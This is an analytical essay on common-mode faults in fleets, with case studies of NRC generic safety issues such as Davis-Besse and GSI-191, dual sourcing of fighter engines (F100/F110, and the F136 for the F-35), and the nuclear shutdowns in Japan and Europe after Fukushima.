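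The NRC also has to justify backfits, its term for new requirements on existing plants. If a plant needs the change to adequately protect the public, or to comply with rules that already apply, the NRC can impose it whatever the cost. For any other improvement, the backfit rule requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. This protects owners from the shifting requirements that made American reactors so expensive to build, but the evidence the NRC needs may be inside plants that nobody has checked for the fault.

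From 1983 to 1999 the NRC's staff ranked generic issues with a similar calculation:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

C is the total cost of developing a fix and applying it everywhere, and N is the number of reactors affected. F is how much the fix would lower each reactor's yearly chance of an accident, T is the average number of years the reactors have left, and D is the total radiation dose the public would receive from an accident, in person-rem. R is therefore the cost of avoiding one person-rem. From 1995 the staff used $2,000 as the dividing line between good and poor value.

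The number of reactors that share a fault affects its priority. Suppose a fix costs $5 million to develop and $600,000 to apply at each reactor (invented figures). It lowers each reactor's yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 50,000 for 20 years, and an accident would cause a dose of one million person-rem. The fix then avoids 400 person-rem per reactor. If 69 reactors need it, the total cost is $46.4 million and R, the cost per person-rem avoided, is about $1,680, which makes the issue high priority. If only seven reactors need it, R is about $3,290 and the issue is medium priority, although the danger at each reactor is the same.

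The NRC's staff used the formula to aid their judgment and ranked the most dangerous issues high regardless of what they cost to fix. For less serious faults, though, fewer reactors share the cost of each solution when a fleet is split into many small groups.

### Cracked nozzles at Oconee and Davis-Besse

The control rods of a pressurized water reactor pass through nozzles, short tubes welded into the lid of the reactor vessel. Manufacturers made most of them from Inconel 600, the alloy that cracked in steam generators. EDF found a leaking nozzle at Bugey 3 in 1991 and later replaced the lids of many of its reactors. American owners and the NRC were less worried because the known cracks ran lengthwise, and such a crack should leak before the nozzle breaks.

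In February 2001 inspectors at Oconee 3, in South Carolina, found deposits of boron around nine nozzles. Two of them had cracks that ran about 165 degrees around the tube. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC sent owners an information notice in April, and on 3 August it issued a bulletin to the owners of all 69 pressurized water reactors.

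These reactors came from three makers. Inconel 600 cracks sooner when it is hot, so engineers ranked the reactors' risk by how long their lids had been in use and at what temperature, rather than by maker, with Oconee 3 as the reference. The bulletin asked owners of reactors within five years of Oconee 3's condition to inspect the nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait.

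Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was in this group and had the same maker as Oconee, Babcock & Wilcox. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor stopped for refueling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down by the end of December, but instead of issuing it they agreed to a shutdown on 16 February.

Inspectors then found cracks through the walls of three nozzles. In early March, one of the nozzles moved while workers were repairing it, and they discovered a cavity in the lid beside it. Boric acid from leaking water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, was left to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Inspectors could not see the metal because deposits had built up on the lid for years and workers had never fully cleaned them off.

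The NRC had warned owners about boric acid corrosion in a 1988 generic letter. The 2001 bulletin was about cracks, and nothing found at Oconee or any other plant had shown how much damage a small leak could do to the lid. The ranking correctly identified Davis-Besse for inspection, but it did not show how bad the damage there was.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had let the reactor keep running largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs, and had in effect demanded proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this and said that safety had guided the decision. Bulletins also depend on truthful answers, and the staff had bad information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

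Within two weeks of the discovery of the cavity at Davis-Besse, the NRC issued another bulletin, and no other reactor turned out to have a comparable cavity. In February 2003, two years after the discovery at Oconee, the NRC ordered regular inspections of the lids of all pressurized water reactors, on a schedule that depended on each reactor's ranking. Davis-Besse did not restart until March 2004.

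### Clogged emergency sumps

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor building, the escaping water and steam can strip insulation and paint from nearby equipment. The debris washes down to a sump in the basement. Emergency pumps draw water from this sump to keep cooling the core, and enough debris could block their supply.

The NRC first listed clogged pump strainers as a safety issue in January 1979 and presented a resolution in October 1985, according to the NRC's *Issue 191*. In 1992 steam from a valve at Barsebäck, a Swedish boiling water reactor, stripped insulation that clogged the strainers protecting the pumps. After similar blockages at American boiling water reactors, the NRC sent their owners bulletins in 1993 and 1996. In September 1996 it opened Generic Safety Issue 191 (GSI-191) to find out whether strainers could also clog in pressurized water reactors.

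The NRC had ranked GSI-191 as high priority by June 1999 and aimed to resolve it by September 2001 (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored*, 2018). That month the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC independently, urged the staff to resolve it "expeditiously" (*Generic Safety Issue-191*, 2001). The staff then passed the issue to the office that regulates reactors, which would deal with it plant by plant. The NRC did not send owners a generic letter until 13 September 2004.

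By March 2018 all the owners had fitted much larger strainers, but the NRC's online dashboard still showed that fewer than half of the affected reactors had made the changes. Lochbaum called this proof of indifference. Much of the remaining work, however, was to prove that the strainers were large enough. Owners had to analyze their own plants, which differed in insulation, piping and the chemicals in the water, and laboratory tests raised new questions. Lochbaum's complaint is still fair in one respect, because for years nobody could say with confidence that the pumps would work.

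The NRC closed GSI-191 on 23 July 2019, nearly 23 years after opening it and 40 years after first listing the problem. Two months later, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still discussing debris that might pass through the strainers and reach the core, according to the committee's agenda, *Technical Evaluation of In-vessel Closure* (2019).

### Issues closed on paper

The NRC considers an issue "resolved" once it has set new requirements or guidance, or has documented a decision that none are needed, even if nothing has been fixed at a plant. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the Project on Government Oversight, attacked this practice. It found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority issues since 1984 without requiring anything of plant owners.

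That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The staff deliberately leaned toward overestimating risk when ranking issues, so they should have expected some to prove minor on closer study. POGO's other figures are more troubling. Owners had not yet made 76 safety improvements that the NRC had decided on, and the NRC had not checked 389 that owners claimed to have made.

The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of cranes that might drop heavy loads, such as a container of spent fuel weighing nearly 100 tons. The NRC made this risk a priority in 1977, closed the issue in 1980 with a report that required nothing, and then sent owners two generic letters. It reopened the issue in 1999. Between 2005 and 2008 it sent three more documents, each stating that owners did not have to act or reply, and then closed the issue again. Owners may have improved their cranes voluntarily, but none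 of these steps would have forced them to.

The NRC (2018) defends the program in a brochure, noting that more than 60 percent of the issues that passed screening since 1983 led to new or revised "regulatory products", which include staff reports and guidance as well as rules. Only 14 percent led to a policy or rule, directly or indirectly, though one of those rules requires every plant to be able to cope with a total loss of alternating current. Neither the NRC's percentages nor POGO's count of 33 closed issues shows how many plants changed as a result.

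### The program in 2025 and 2026

The program is now nearly empty. The NRC's *Generic Issue Management Control System Report* for the six months to March 2020 covered two open issues and one proposal. By October 2021 there were none, according to the NRC. The proposal concerned powerful electrical arcs in equipment containing aluminum. The program accepts only issues whose risk the staff can estimate, so a hazard can be dropped because too little is known about it. The staff withdrew this proposal because they needed long-term research to judge the risk.

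The NRC still had no generic issues from April to September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. American reactors do have shared faults, but the NRC handles many of them through inspections, bulletins and industry programs. The research office, which runs the generic issues program, may also shrink. The NRC plans to "right-size" its research, according to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

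The NRC is also proposing to drop "increased standardization" as a ground for ordering changes to new reactors. The ground currently applies to standard designs that the NRC has certified for several plants to use, and to plants built from them. King (2026), in *Annual Report on the Review Activities*, reports that the NRC's committee on backfits endorsed dropping it.

Power Magazine reports that the change is part of a proposed rule the NRC issued on 1 July. The rule follows a May 2025 presidential order that told the NRC to set strict thresholds for design changes during construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Builders would face fewer interruptions, which would probably save a lot of money, judging by past American construction costs. But the proposal would also make it easier for owners to change their own plants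 during construction, so reactors built to one certified design could end up different from one another.

### Airworthiness directives

Aviation regulators have a more direct tool, the airworthiness directive. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other product and judges that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. This test is close to the definition of a generic defect. Each directive lists the models it covers, often with serial numbers, and sets a deadline for the required work. For foreign-made aircraft, the FAA usually starts from the directive issued by the regulator in the manufacturer's home country.

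Most directives take months. The FAA publishes a proposal, usually allows 45 days for comments and then issues the final rule. If the danger is urgent, the agency can skip the comment period or send an emergency directive straight to owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, and EASA issued its A320 order on the evening Airbus announced the fault.

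A directive is part of aviation law, and each flight that breaks it is a separate violation. An airline cannot comply by sending a letter that justifies a delay, though it can ask the FAA to approve another method that is equally safe. The FAA estimates the cost of compliance, but its rules for directives have no cost test like the backfit rule's.

This power is useful only if the regulator orders the right thing. The FAA's first directive on the MAX and its inspection orders before the Aloha accident were both inadequate.

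### Sorting a mixed fleet

The type certificate makes it easier to write a directive, because the regulator already knows which aircraft share a design and the manufacturer has records of how it built each one. Most American reactors have no equivalent. Each has its own license and its own history of approved changes, so the NRC often has to ask owners what their plants contain before it can decide which are at risk.

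The American fleet had generic defects despite its variety of designs. Nozzles cracked in Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors because both used the same alloy. The sump problem concerned all 69 pressurized water reactors and, before them, General Electric's boiling water reactors.

Differences between plants did help in the nozzle case, since reactors with cooler or newer lids could safely wait longer for an inspection. Engineers could sort the reactors quickly because they knew the age and temperature of every lid. The sumps had no such simple measure, so owners had to study their plants one at a time. In France, one study can often cover a whole series of reactors.

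## Buying engines from two makers

The US Air Force deliberately acquired two makes of fighter engine, whereas American reactors came to differ because dozens of utilities each chose their own builders. The Air Force paid a second company to develop an engine after the first company's was already in service. Procurement officials call this dual sourcing, which means buying the same function from two makers with different designs. Its supporters expect competition to lower both makers' prices and make them more responsive. They also expect that if a fault grounds the aircraft with one make of engine, those with the other can keep flying.

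### The trouble with the F100

Pratt & Whitney won the contract to develop the F100 engine in February 1970. The Air Force put two in each F-15, and in 1975 it also chose the F100 for the single-engine F-16. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) notes that this left the Air Force dependent on Pratt for high-performance fighter engines for the foreseeable future.

The F100 was far more powerful for its weight than earlier engines, but it was prone to stall stagnation, a disturbance in the airflow that did not clear by itself. The pilot had to shut the engine down and restart it in the air. By July 1977 there had been 223 of these stalls in F-15s. An F-15 pilot could fly on the other engine during the restart, but the F-16 had only one engine, so its pilot would have to restart it, make an emergency landing or eject.

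The engine also wore out early. Its designers had allowed for 1,765 full swings of the throttle in 3,000 hours. Pilots flew the new aircraft so aggressively that the Air Force came to expect 10,360 swings in 2,000 hours, nearly nine times as many per hour. Each swing heats and cools the turbine, and enough of them will crack its blades. When mechanics checked 557 engines with a fiber-optic scope, they rejected 23 percent.

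Pratt and the Air Force disagreed about who should pay for repairs. Pratt's lawyers argued that the engine met the contract's specifications. In 1975 the Air Force had agreed to drop a clause obliging Pratt to correct deficiencies, partly because it feared for the finances of its only supplier. Pratt still improved the engine before the Air Force had an alternative, and the stall rate fell from 9 per 1,000 engine hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977.

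General Electric (GE) had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstration engine based on the one it had designed for the B-1 bomber, according to Camm's RAND study for the Air Force, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*. The Air Force began funding the engine in 1979, after Congress ordered the program as a fallback in case repairs to the existing engines failed. In 1980 GAO, the congressional audit office now called the Government Accountability Office, doubted that the engine would be ready if the Air Force needed it. The engine became better known for the competition it started than for its original purpose as a fallback.

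### The split award of 1984

The prospect of competition led Pratt to offer the Air Force better prices and warranties before anyone had ordered a GE engine. The offer included terms Pratt had refused in 1977 and 1978, but it required the Air Force to drop the competition. The Air Force rejected it in February 1983.

On 3 February 1984 the Air Force divided an order of 160 engines for fiscal year 1985. GE won 120, for F-16s, and Pratt won 40, for F-15s. The Air Force had already bought another 120 engines from Pratt without competition to keep aircraft production on schedule, so Pratt supplied 160 of that year's 280 engines, or 57 percent. Newspapers reported that GE had taken three quarters of the business, which was true only of the 160 engines divided in February.

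According to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), the two offers were comparable for the whole order, and splitting it cost more than giving it all to either company. Pratt had tried to make a split unattractive. Air Force officials told Congress that for anything less than the whole order, Pratt's warranty charge rose to about three times what they expected the engine to cost in the field, while GE's warranty became cheaper. The Air Force justified the extra cost by citing savings in future competitions, more responsive contractors, a larger production base for wartime and protection from production disruption.

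The two companies competed again each year. The table combines the Air Force's announcement with figures from the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force* and the newspaper's later reports.

| Fiscal year | GE | Pratt |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, competed engines only | 120 (75%) | 40 (25%) |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1987 | 205 (56%) | 160 (44%) |
| 1990 | 93 (40%) | 138 (60%) |

The Los Angeles Times reported that Pratt first won the larger share for fiscal year 1988. The Congressional Research Service (2006) says the contest ran from 1984 to 1994.

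### Competition and insurance compared

GE's new F110 eliminated stall stagnation in tests, and Pratt's improved F100 solved the same problems by changing selected parts. Camm found that, beginning in 1986, the makers delivered both engines on schedule and without cost overruns. The Air Force had expected support costs to fall by about half.

Competition only partly explains the engines' reliability. Both companies modified existing engines, which kept the technical risk low, and an experienced Air Force office managed the work. Participants told Camm that the warranties did not change the designs. They thought the warranties mattered because they made each bidder reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. A company with doubts about its engine would have to charge more to guarantee it. Drewes worried that the Air Force would waste these guarantees because, unlike airlines, it had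 no office to track repairs and claim what the manufacturer owed.

The best-known estimate of savings comes from *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), testimony to Congress by Michael Sullivan, a GAO official. He said that in its first four years the contest saved nearly 30 percent on buying engines, about 16 percent on operating and supporting them, and about 21 percent over their whole life. These figures are uncertain because they compare costs with the program's baseline estimate, and nobody knows what Pratt alone would have charged. Most of the support savings must have been forecasts, since the new engines reached the field only in 1986.

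GE's engine was also unusually cheap to introduce. President Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber, so the fighter and bomber programs could share parts, training, manuals and maintenance equipment. A colonel who worked on the fighter engine told Drewes that it could not have competed without these savings. A buyer without a bomber program to share the costs would pay more for a second supplier.

Pratt's change of terms in 1983 is better evidence that competition helped than the savings estimate is, because Pratt offered what it had earlier refused once it faced a credible rival. The benefit has lasted. When the Air Force later sought engines for the F-15EX, a new version of the F-15, both companies bid, and GE won a contract worth up to nearly $1.6 billion, according to Defense Daily.

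The argument that buying engines from two makers protects against a fleet-wide grounding rests more on reasoning than on a record of groundings avoided. Most F-16s with GE engines have a larger air inlet than those with Pratt engines, so mechanics cannot simply swap one engine for the other. If a fault grounded every F-16 with a Pratt engine, the Air Force would have to rely on those with GE engines until engineers found a repair, which would still be much better than grounding them all.

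A second maker protects a fleet against both factory shutdowns and design faults only if it builds a different design. In the mid-1980s the Navy hired Pratt to build GE's F404 engine from GE's drawings. This could have helped if a strike or fire had closed GE's factory, but a design fault would have affected both companies' engines. Officials told Sullivan that the arrangement made the companies somewhat more responsive but gave them no reason to improve the design. Even a different design may not protect against problems at a shared supplier. Strikes at two of Pratt's suppliers, Ladish and Fafnir, had earlier delayed F100 parts, and GE's separate design would have protected the Air Force only if GE had bought such parts elsewhere.

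### The price of a second F-35 engine

The F-35's only engine is the Pratt & Whitney F135. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to develop an alternative, and GE and Rolls-Royce designed the F136. Either engine had to fit any F-35, which would have made a second supplier more useful than it was for the F-16. By March 2007 the government had committed about $1.4 billion to the F136.

The Pentagon tried to cancel the F136 in its budget for fiscal year 2007, but Congress kept funding it until 2010. Two Pentagon advisory groups, in 1998 and 2002, had recommended keeping it. They rated the likely cost savings as marginal and the benefits to fleet readiness and contractor responsiveness as significant. Even so, much of the later debate was about whether the F136 would save money.

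Estimates of the extra cost differed widely. The table shows the main ones, including those in two GAO papers, *Joint Strike Fighter* (a 2010 update) and *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011), which cites the Pentagon's figure.

| Estimate | Extra cost of the F136 | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, orders split 70/30 | $3.6 billion | 10.3% |
| Sullivan, orders split 50/50 | $4.5 billion | 12.3% |
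| GAO, 2010 | $4.5–5.7 billion | 10.1–12.6% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2007 | About $8.8 billion | About 18%, or 40% on purchases alone |
| Pentagon, 2010 | $2.9 billion through 2016 | Not given |

Sullivan's figures show why the answers varied so much. He put the remaining cost of the F135 program at $53.4 billion in 2002 dollars. Of that, $1 billion was for development, and competition could lower only the other $52.4 billion. Splitting purchases equally between the two engines would add $4.5 billion, or 8.6 percent of the $52.4 billion. To break even, competition would have to save 12.3 percent, because the government would pay for the second engine early and recover the money over decades.

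Support accounted for $31.6 billion of the total and for most of the possible savings. If competition lowered only the other $20.8 billion, it would have to save 22 percent of that to repay the investment, even before allowing for the delay. For this reason, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, doubted that the F136 would pay for itself unless the two makers also competed over maintenance. The Pentagon had little experience with maintenance contests. The 21 percent saving estimated for the F-16 would have repaid the investment comfortably, but only if the F-35 contest had worked equally well.

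Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of procurement, told a House hearing that the Pentagon had not "been able to substantiate those hypothesized savings", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Pentagon's own $2.9 billion estimate was also weak, because it covered only the years to 2016 and left out later savings. GAO criticized the estimate for relying on 2007 data and for assuming four years of buying the F136 without competition, which might not be necessary, the magazine reported. According to GAO, by September 2011 the Pentagon had not done a full analysis of costs and benefits in more than four years.

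By then the government had terminated the program, in April 2011 (Gertler, *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, 2011). GE and Rolls-Royce offered to pay for development in 2011 and 2012 themselves, but gave up on 2 December 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, 2012).

### The case for one engine

A company that makes every engine learns faster. In Sullivan's equal split, $3 billion of the extra $4.5 billion came from higher prices per engine, because each maker would produce fewer. That would have raised the purchase cost by 17 percent. If halving a maker's output raises the cost that much, each doubling lowers it by about 15 percent, nearly twice the saving estimated for repeating a reactor design. A fleet with one type of engine also needs only one set of spare parts, tools and repair training.

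GAO counted an F-35 engine as mature after 200,000 flight hours across the aircraft's three versions. If two engines split the flying equally, each would take twice as long to reach that total, and faults that appear only with experience would emerge later.

The Lexington Institute, a think tank that has received money from defense contractors, argued that two engines would also hold back improvements, because they had to be interchangeable and the Pentagon could not raise the thrust of one without raising the other's. The F136 would also enter service in a single-engine fighter, while the F135 was derived from the F119, which had matured in the twin-engine F-22. This concern is serious because a failure that an F-22 might survive could destroy an F-35. But the F100 had also entered service in a twin-engine fighter, and it still gave pilots of the single-engine F-16 trouble.

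Sullivan noted that the F135 shares many parts and processes with the F119, from which it was derived, so a fault could affect both engines and ground most of America's newest fighters at once. But he agreed with the Pentagon that an engine problem was unlikely to ground a whole modern fleet.

### Engine trouble after the cancellation

On 23 June 2014 an F-35A caught fire while taking off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot escaped. Fan blades had rubbed too hard against a seal, which overheated and cracked the rotor, and pieces tore through a fuel tank. The Pentagon grounded all F-35s on 3 July and let them fly again on 15 July, with limits on speed and maneuvers and an engine inspection every three flight hours.

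The grounding did little harm because only about 100 of the aircraft were flying and none had entered combat service. Grounding them for 12 days lost roughly 1,200 aircraft-days, about a third as many as the 737 MAX 9 grounding did. The F136 might have kept a few F-35s flying. Under the plan Sullivan described, the Pentagon would have ordered the first production F136s in fiscal year 2010. Aircraft took two years to deliver, so by mid-2014 most of the fleet would still have had Pratt engines.

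In December 2022 another engine problem, a damaging vibration, caused an F-35B to crash in Fort Worth, Texas. Pratt stopped delivering engines for about two months, and the program later required a small modification to every F-35 in service. Mechanics could do the work in hours. A second type of engine would have left fewer aircraft to modify, but avoiding such a quick repair would not justify buying one.

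A shortage of power modules did more lasting damage. The power module is the hottest part of the engine, where fuel burns and drives the turbine. Protective coatings on the turbine blades wore out sooner than expected, and repair shops could not keep up. By July 2021, 46 F-35s could not fly for lack of a working engine, although no regulator or commander had grounded them. The US Air Force owned 41 of these, about 15 percent of its F-35s.

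It is uncertain how much the F136 would have helped. Its repair shops would have taken some of the repair work, and because the engines were interchangeable, an aircraft waiting for one could have used the other. But the F135 wore out early partly because the aircraft's electronics needed more cooling air than the engine was designed to supply, which made it run hotter. The F136 would have had to meet the same demand, and might have worn out early too.

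### How much grounding would repay a second engine

Sullivan's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the F136 would have been worth as insurance. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $338 billion on 2,443 aircraft, each with a life of 30 years, or about $4.6 million per aircraft per year and $11.3 billion per year for the fleet. The estimate assumes that losing an aircraft for a year costs the country what it pays for a year of its use.

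As in the model of several designs, a second engine type that is equally prone to faults helps only if large groundings do disproportionately more harm than small ones. Suppose older fighters could replace only half the F-35s. If each engine type powered half the fleet, a fault in one would cause no shortage, whereas a fault in an engine used by the whole fleet would leave half its work undone, at a cost of $5.6 billion a year.

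A second engine would repay its extra $4.5 billion if relying on a single engine would ground the fleet for a total of about 290 days over the life of the program, 24 times as long as in 2014. A 48 percent chance of one grounding as long as the FAA's 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX would also be enough. These figures slightly overstate the case for a second engine, because they leave out the delay before a grounding might happen and the chance that both engines fail together.

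The result depends heavily on the value of an aircraft. In a war, a missing fighter might cost the country ten times what it normally pays for one, and the F136 would then repay its cost if the chance of a 20-month grounding were only about 5 percent. Savings from competition would also lower the required chance. At the ordinary value of an aircraft, savings of 8 percent, about two thirds of the 12.3 percent needed, would lower it from 48 to 17 percent.

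Judging by the peacetime figures, protection against a grounding was a weak reason on its own to buy the F136. The best case for the engine combined a modest saving with protection against a long grounding at a bad time. Whether the Pentagon was right to cancel it depends largely on how likely such a grounding was, which nobody has estimated well.

### Upgrading the engine instead of replacing it

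The Pentagon had another chance to introduce a different engine when it planned Block 4, a set of more powerful sensors and weapons for the F-35. GE proposed a new engine, the XA100, while Pratt proposed rebuilding the core of the F135. According to American Machinist's *Pratt Proceeding with F135 Engine Update*, the Pentagon chose Pratt's core upgrade instead of fitting a new engine to more than 1,300 aircraft already in service. Keeping the F135 also avoided the difficulty of making GE's engine work in the Marine Corps version, which lands vertically.

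In 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, GAO urged Congress to make the Pentagon report on the F-35's engine upgrade separately from the rest of the program, so that the upgrade's cost and schedule would be easier to follow. Otherwise, problems with the engine could go unnoticed in the much larger budget for the aircraft. A rival engine would have given officials another way to judge Pratt's price.

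The upgrade passed a design review in September 2026, according to Pratt & Whitney (2026). The Air Force has asked for $317.5 million for F-35 engine work in fiscal year 2027, up from about $121 million the year before (Flash, *Νέα «καρδιά» για τα F-35*). Pratt is still the only supplier of the F135, and in August 2026 the Pentagon awarded it a $1.29 billion contract for spare parts (Brooks, *Pratt & Whitney Awarded $1.3B for F135 Supplies*).

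Pratt says it can install the new core in existing engines as well as new ones, and will keep most parts in common. This makes the upgrade cheaper to support, but a fault in the core could eventually affect all three versions of the aircraft. An Air Force official expects ground tests in late 2027 and flight tests around 2030, according to Defense Daily's *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Set For Key Design Review Next Month*. Block 4 should begin in 2031. If the schedule holds, the Pentagon will have only about a year of flying in which to find any weakness in the new core before it starts fitting it across the fleet.

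## Why different reactor designs were shut down together after Fukushima

A second engine design protects an air force from having its whole fleet grounded at once only if the people who order groundings treat the two designs differently. Japan had two main kinds of reactor at the time of the Fukushima accident, and within 14 months it had shut down every reactor of both kinds.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) plant on Japan's east coast. A tsunami then flooded the plant's emergency generators, batteries and switchboards. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down. Thirty of Japan's 54 reactors, including these three, were boiling water reactors. The other 24 were pressurized water reactors, most of them in the west of the country.

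A shutdown can spread through regulators, courts and voters even among reactors that share no parts. Countries with nuclear power differed greatly in how far they let this political contagion go.

### How every Japanese reactor stopped

After the accident, Japan's reactors shut down one by one as they came due for the inspection the law required about every 13 months. No single order covered the whole fleet. Operators usually restarted a reactor soon after its inspection, but the government effectively froze restarts, according to the Foreign Press Center Japan's *All Nuke Reactors Shut Down; Can Operation be Resumed by Summer?* (2012). In July 2011 the government told utilities to carry out stress tests before restarting, which are calculations of how severe an earthquake, flood or loss of power a plant could survive. Hamaoka, a plant in an area with a high earthquake risk, stopped early,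 in May 2011, because the prime minister asked its owner to close it.

Tomari 3, a pressurized water reactor on the northern island of Hokkaido, was the last to stop, on 5 May 2012. World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* (2012) put the cost of extra fuel imports at about $40 billion a year and reported a forecast of a 12 percent electricity shortage that summer. The Nikkei newspaper's estimate was lower, at 2 trillion yen (about $25 billion at the time).

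Two pressurized water reactors, Ohi 3 and 4, had passed the first stage of their stress tests when the prime minister and three other ministers approved their restart in April 2012. Neighboring prefectures and the city of Osaka, the utility's largest shareholder, objected, but the reactors restarted that summer and ran until September 2013, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan's new regulator. Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015.

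The old regulator had checked only that a single failure would not damage a reactor's core. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) adds that operators had decided for themselves how to prepare for worse accidents, and that no law let the regulator apply new rules to existing plants. The pressurized water reactors in western Japan had passed the same weak checks as Fukushima Daiichi. The accident was therefore evidence against the safety of every reactor the old regulator had approved, so stopping the pressurized water reactors was more reasonable than their different design suggests.

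### Restarting one reactor at a time

The new rules took effect on 8 July 2013 and applied to existing plants. Their main purpose was to prevent common-cause failures. Each plant needed two independent connections to the grid, batteries that would last 24 hours instead of 30 minutes, and additional generators, some of them mobile. Operators also had to prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record.

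The table shows what happened to the 50 reactors that remained after TEPCO formally closed Fukushima Daiichi 1 to 4. The counts come from the plant list in *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body.

| Type | Reactors left in 2012 | Restarted by August 2026 | Closed for good | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | 24 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
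| Boiling water | 26 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The 15 restarted reactors have a combined capacity of 14.6 GW, according to JAIF (2026), or 44 percent of the capacity of the 33 reactors that could still operate. Some of the 15 were closed for inspection in August 2026. Japan generated 9 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2024, compared with about 30 percent before the accident.

All 12 pressurized water reactors that have restarted did so before any boiling water reactor. By JAIF's dates, the regulator took an average of 26 months to approve those 12 and 64 months to approve the five boiling water reactors that have passed. It had given pressurized water reactors five more years to install filtered vents, which release pressure from the containment while trapping most of the radioactive particles. The Japan Times' *Filter issue clouds restart of BWRs* (2013) reported that boiling water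 reactors would not restart without the vents. Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan's NRA tightens cooling requirements for BWRs* reported that the regulator later also required new emergency cooling systems at boiling water reactors.

Location also affected the outcome. Most pressurized water reactors are in the west. No reactor in the east restarted until 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan has restarted 14 nuclear reactors* (2025). Two reactors go against the pattern of their type or region. Shimane 2, a boiling water reactor in the west, waited almost eight years for approval, while Tomari 3, a pressurized water reactor in the north, waited 12. In 2024 the regulator refused to approve another pressurized water reactor, Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

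Approval did not guarantee a restart. Utilities wait for the consent of local governments, though JAIF notes that this consent is not legally binding. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a TEPCO reactor, passed its review in December 2017, but the governor of Niigata did not accept its restart until November 2025. Courts also blocked three pressurized water reactors that had passed the new rules. In 2016 a court in a neighboring prefecture barred Kansai Electric from running Takahama 3 and 4, but an appeal court lifted the ban a year later. In 2017 a court in Hiroshima stopped Ikata 3 because of the risk from a volcano.

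### Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium

On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, the German government announced that it would stop the seven oldest reactors for three months. Four were pressurized water reactors and three were boiling water reactors. An eighth, Krümmel, was already idle. In May the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants had better protection against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima Daiichi. Parliament nevertheless passed a law that summer closing all eight for good and the other nine by the end of 2022.

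*Same events, different trajectories* (Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) traces Germany's decision to shut down reactors to a 2002 law that had already banned new ones and limited the lives of existing ones. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended some of those lives in 2010, and after Fukushima it feared losing votes if it kept to that policy. Courts later found the 2011 order to stop the two reactors at Biblis unlawful, partly because the state had not shown that they were dangerous, but by then the reactors had been closed by law.

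Switzerland suspended its plans for new reactors on 14 March 2011. In May it decided not to replace its five existing reactors, but it did not order any of them to shut down. Belgium already had a 2003 law requiring its seven reactors to close after 40 years. The government had agreed in 2009 to keep the three oldest running longer, but after Fukushima the parties forming a new coalition returned to the 2003 timetable, provided they could find enough replacement power.

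Italy had already closed its last three reactors after a 1987 referendum prompted by the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, although they were of three different types and none had Chernobyl's design. In June 2011 Italians voted overwhelmingly against building new ones.

### Countries that inspected and kept running

In March 2011 EU leaders asked for stress tests of all EU reactors. Operators assessed their plants against earthquakes, floods, loss of power, loss of cooling water and severe accidents. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that no reactor needed to close for technical reasons, but that nearly all needed improvements, at a total cost of €10 billion to €25 billion.

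Japan borrowed the idea of the test but kept reactors shut until the authorities accepted their results. In Europe, reactors kept running unless the test gave a reason to stop them.

ASN found in early 2012 that France's reactors were safe enough to keep running, but only if EDF made them better able to withstand extreme events. EDF set up a rapid-response force that could bring pumps and generators to any of its plants. Because the plants are so alike, the same equipment and training serve many of them. Britain's chief nuclear inspector also saw no reason to stop any reactors. Almost all of them were gas-cooled, but his main reason was that earthquakes and tsunamis on the scale of those at Fukushima do not threaten Britain.

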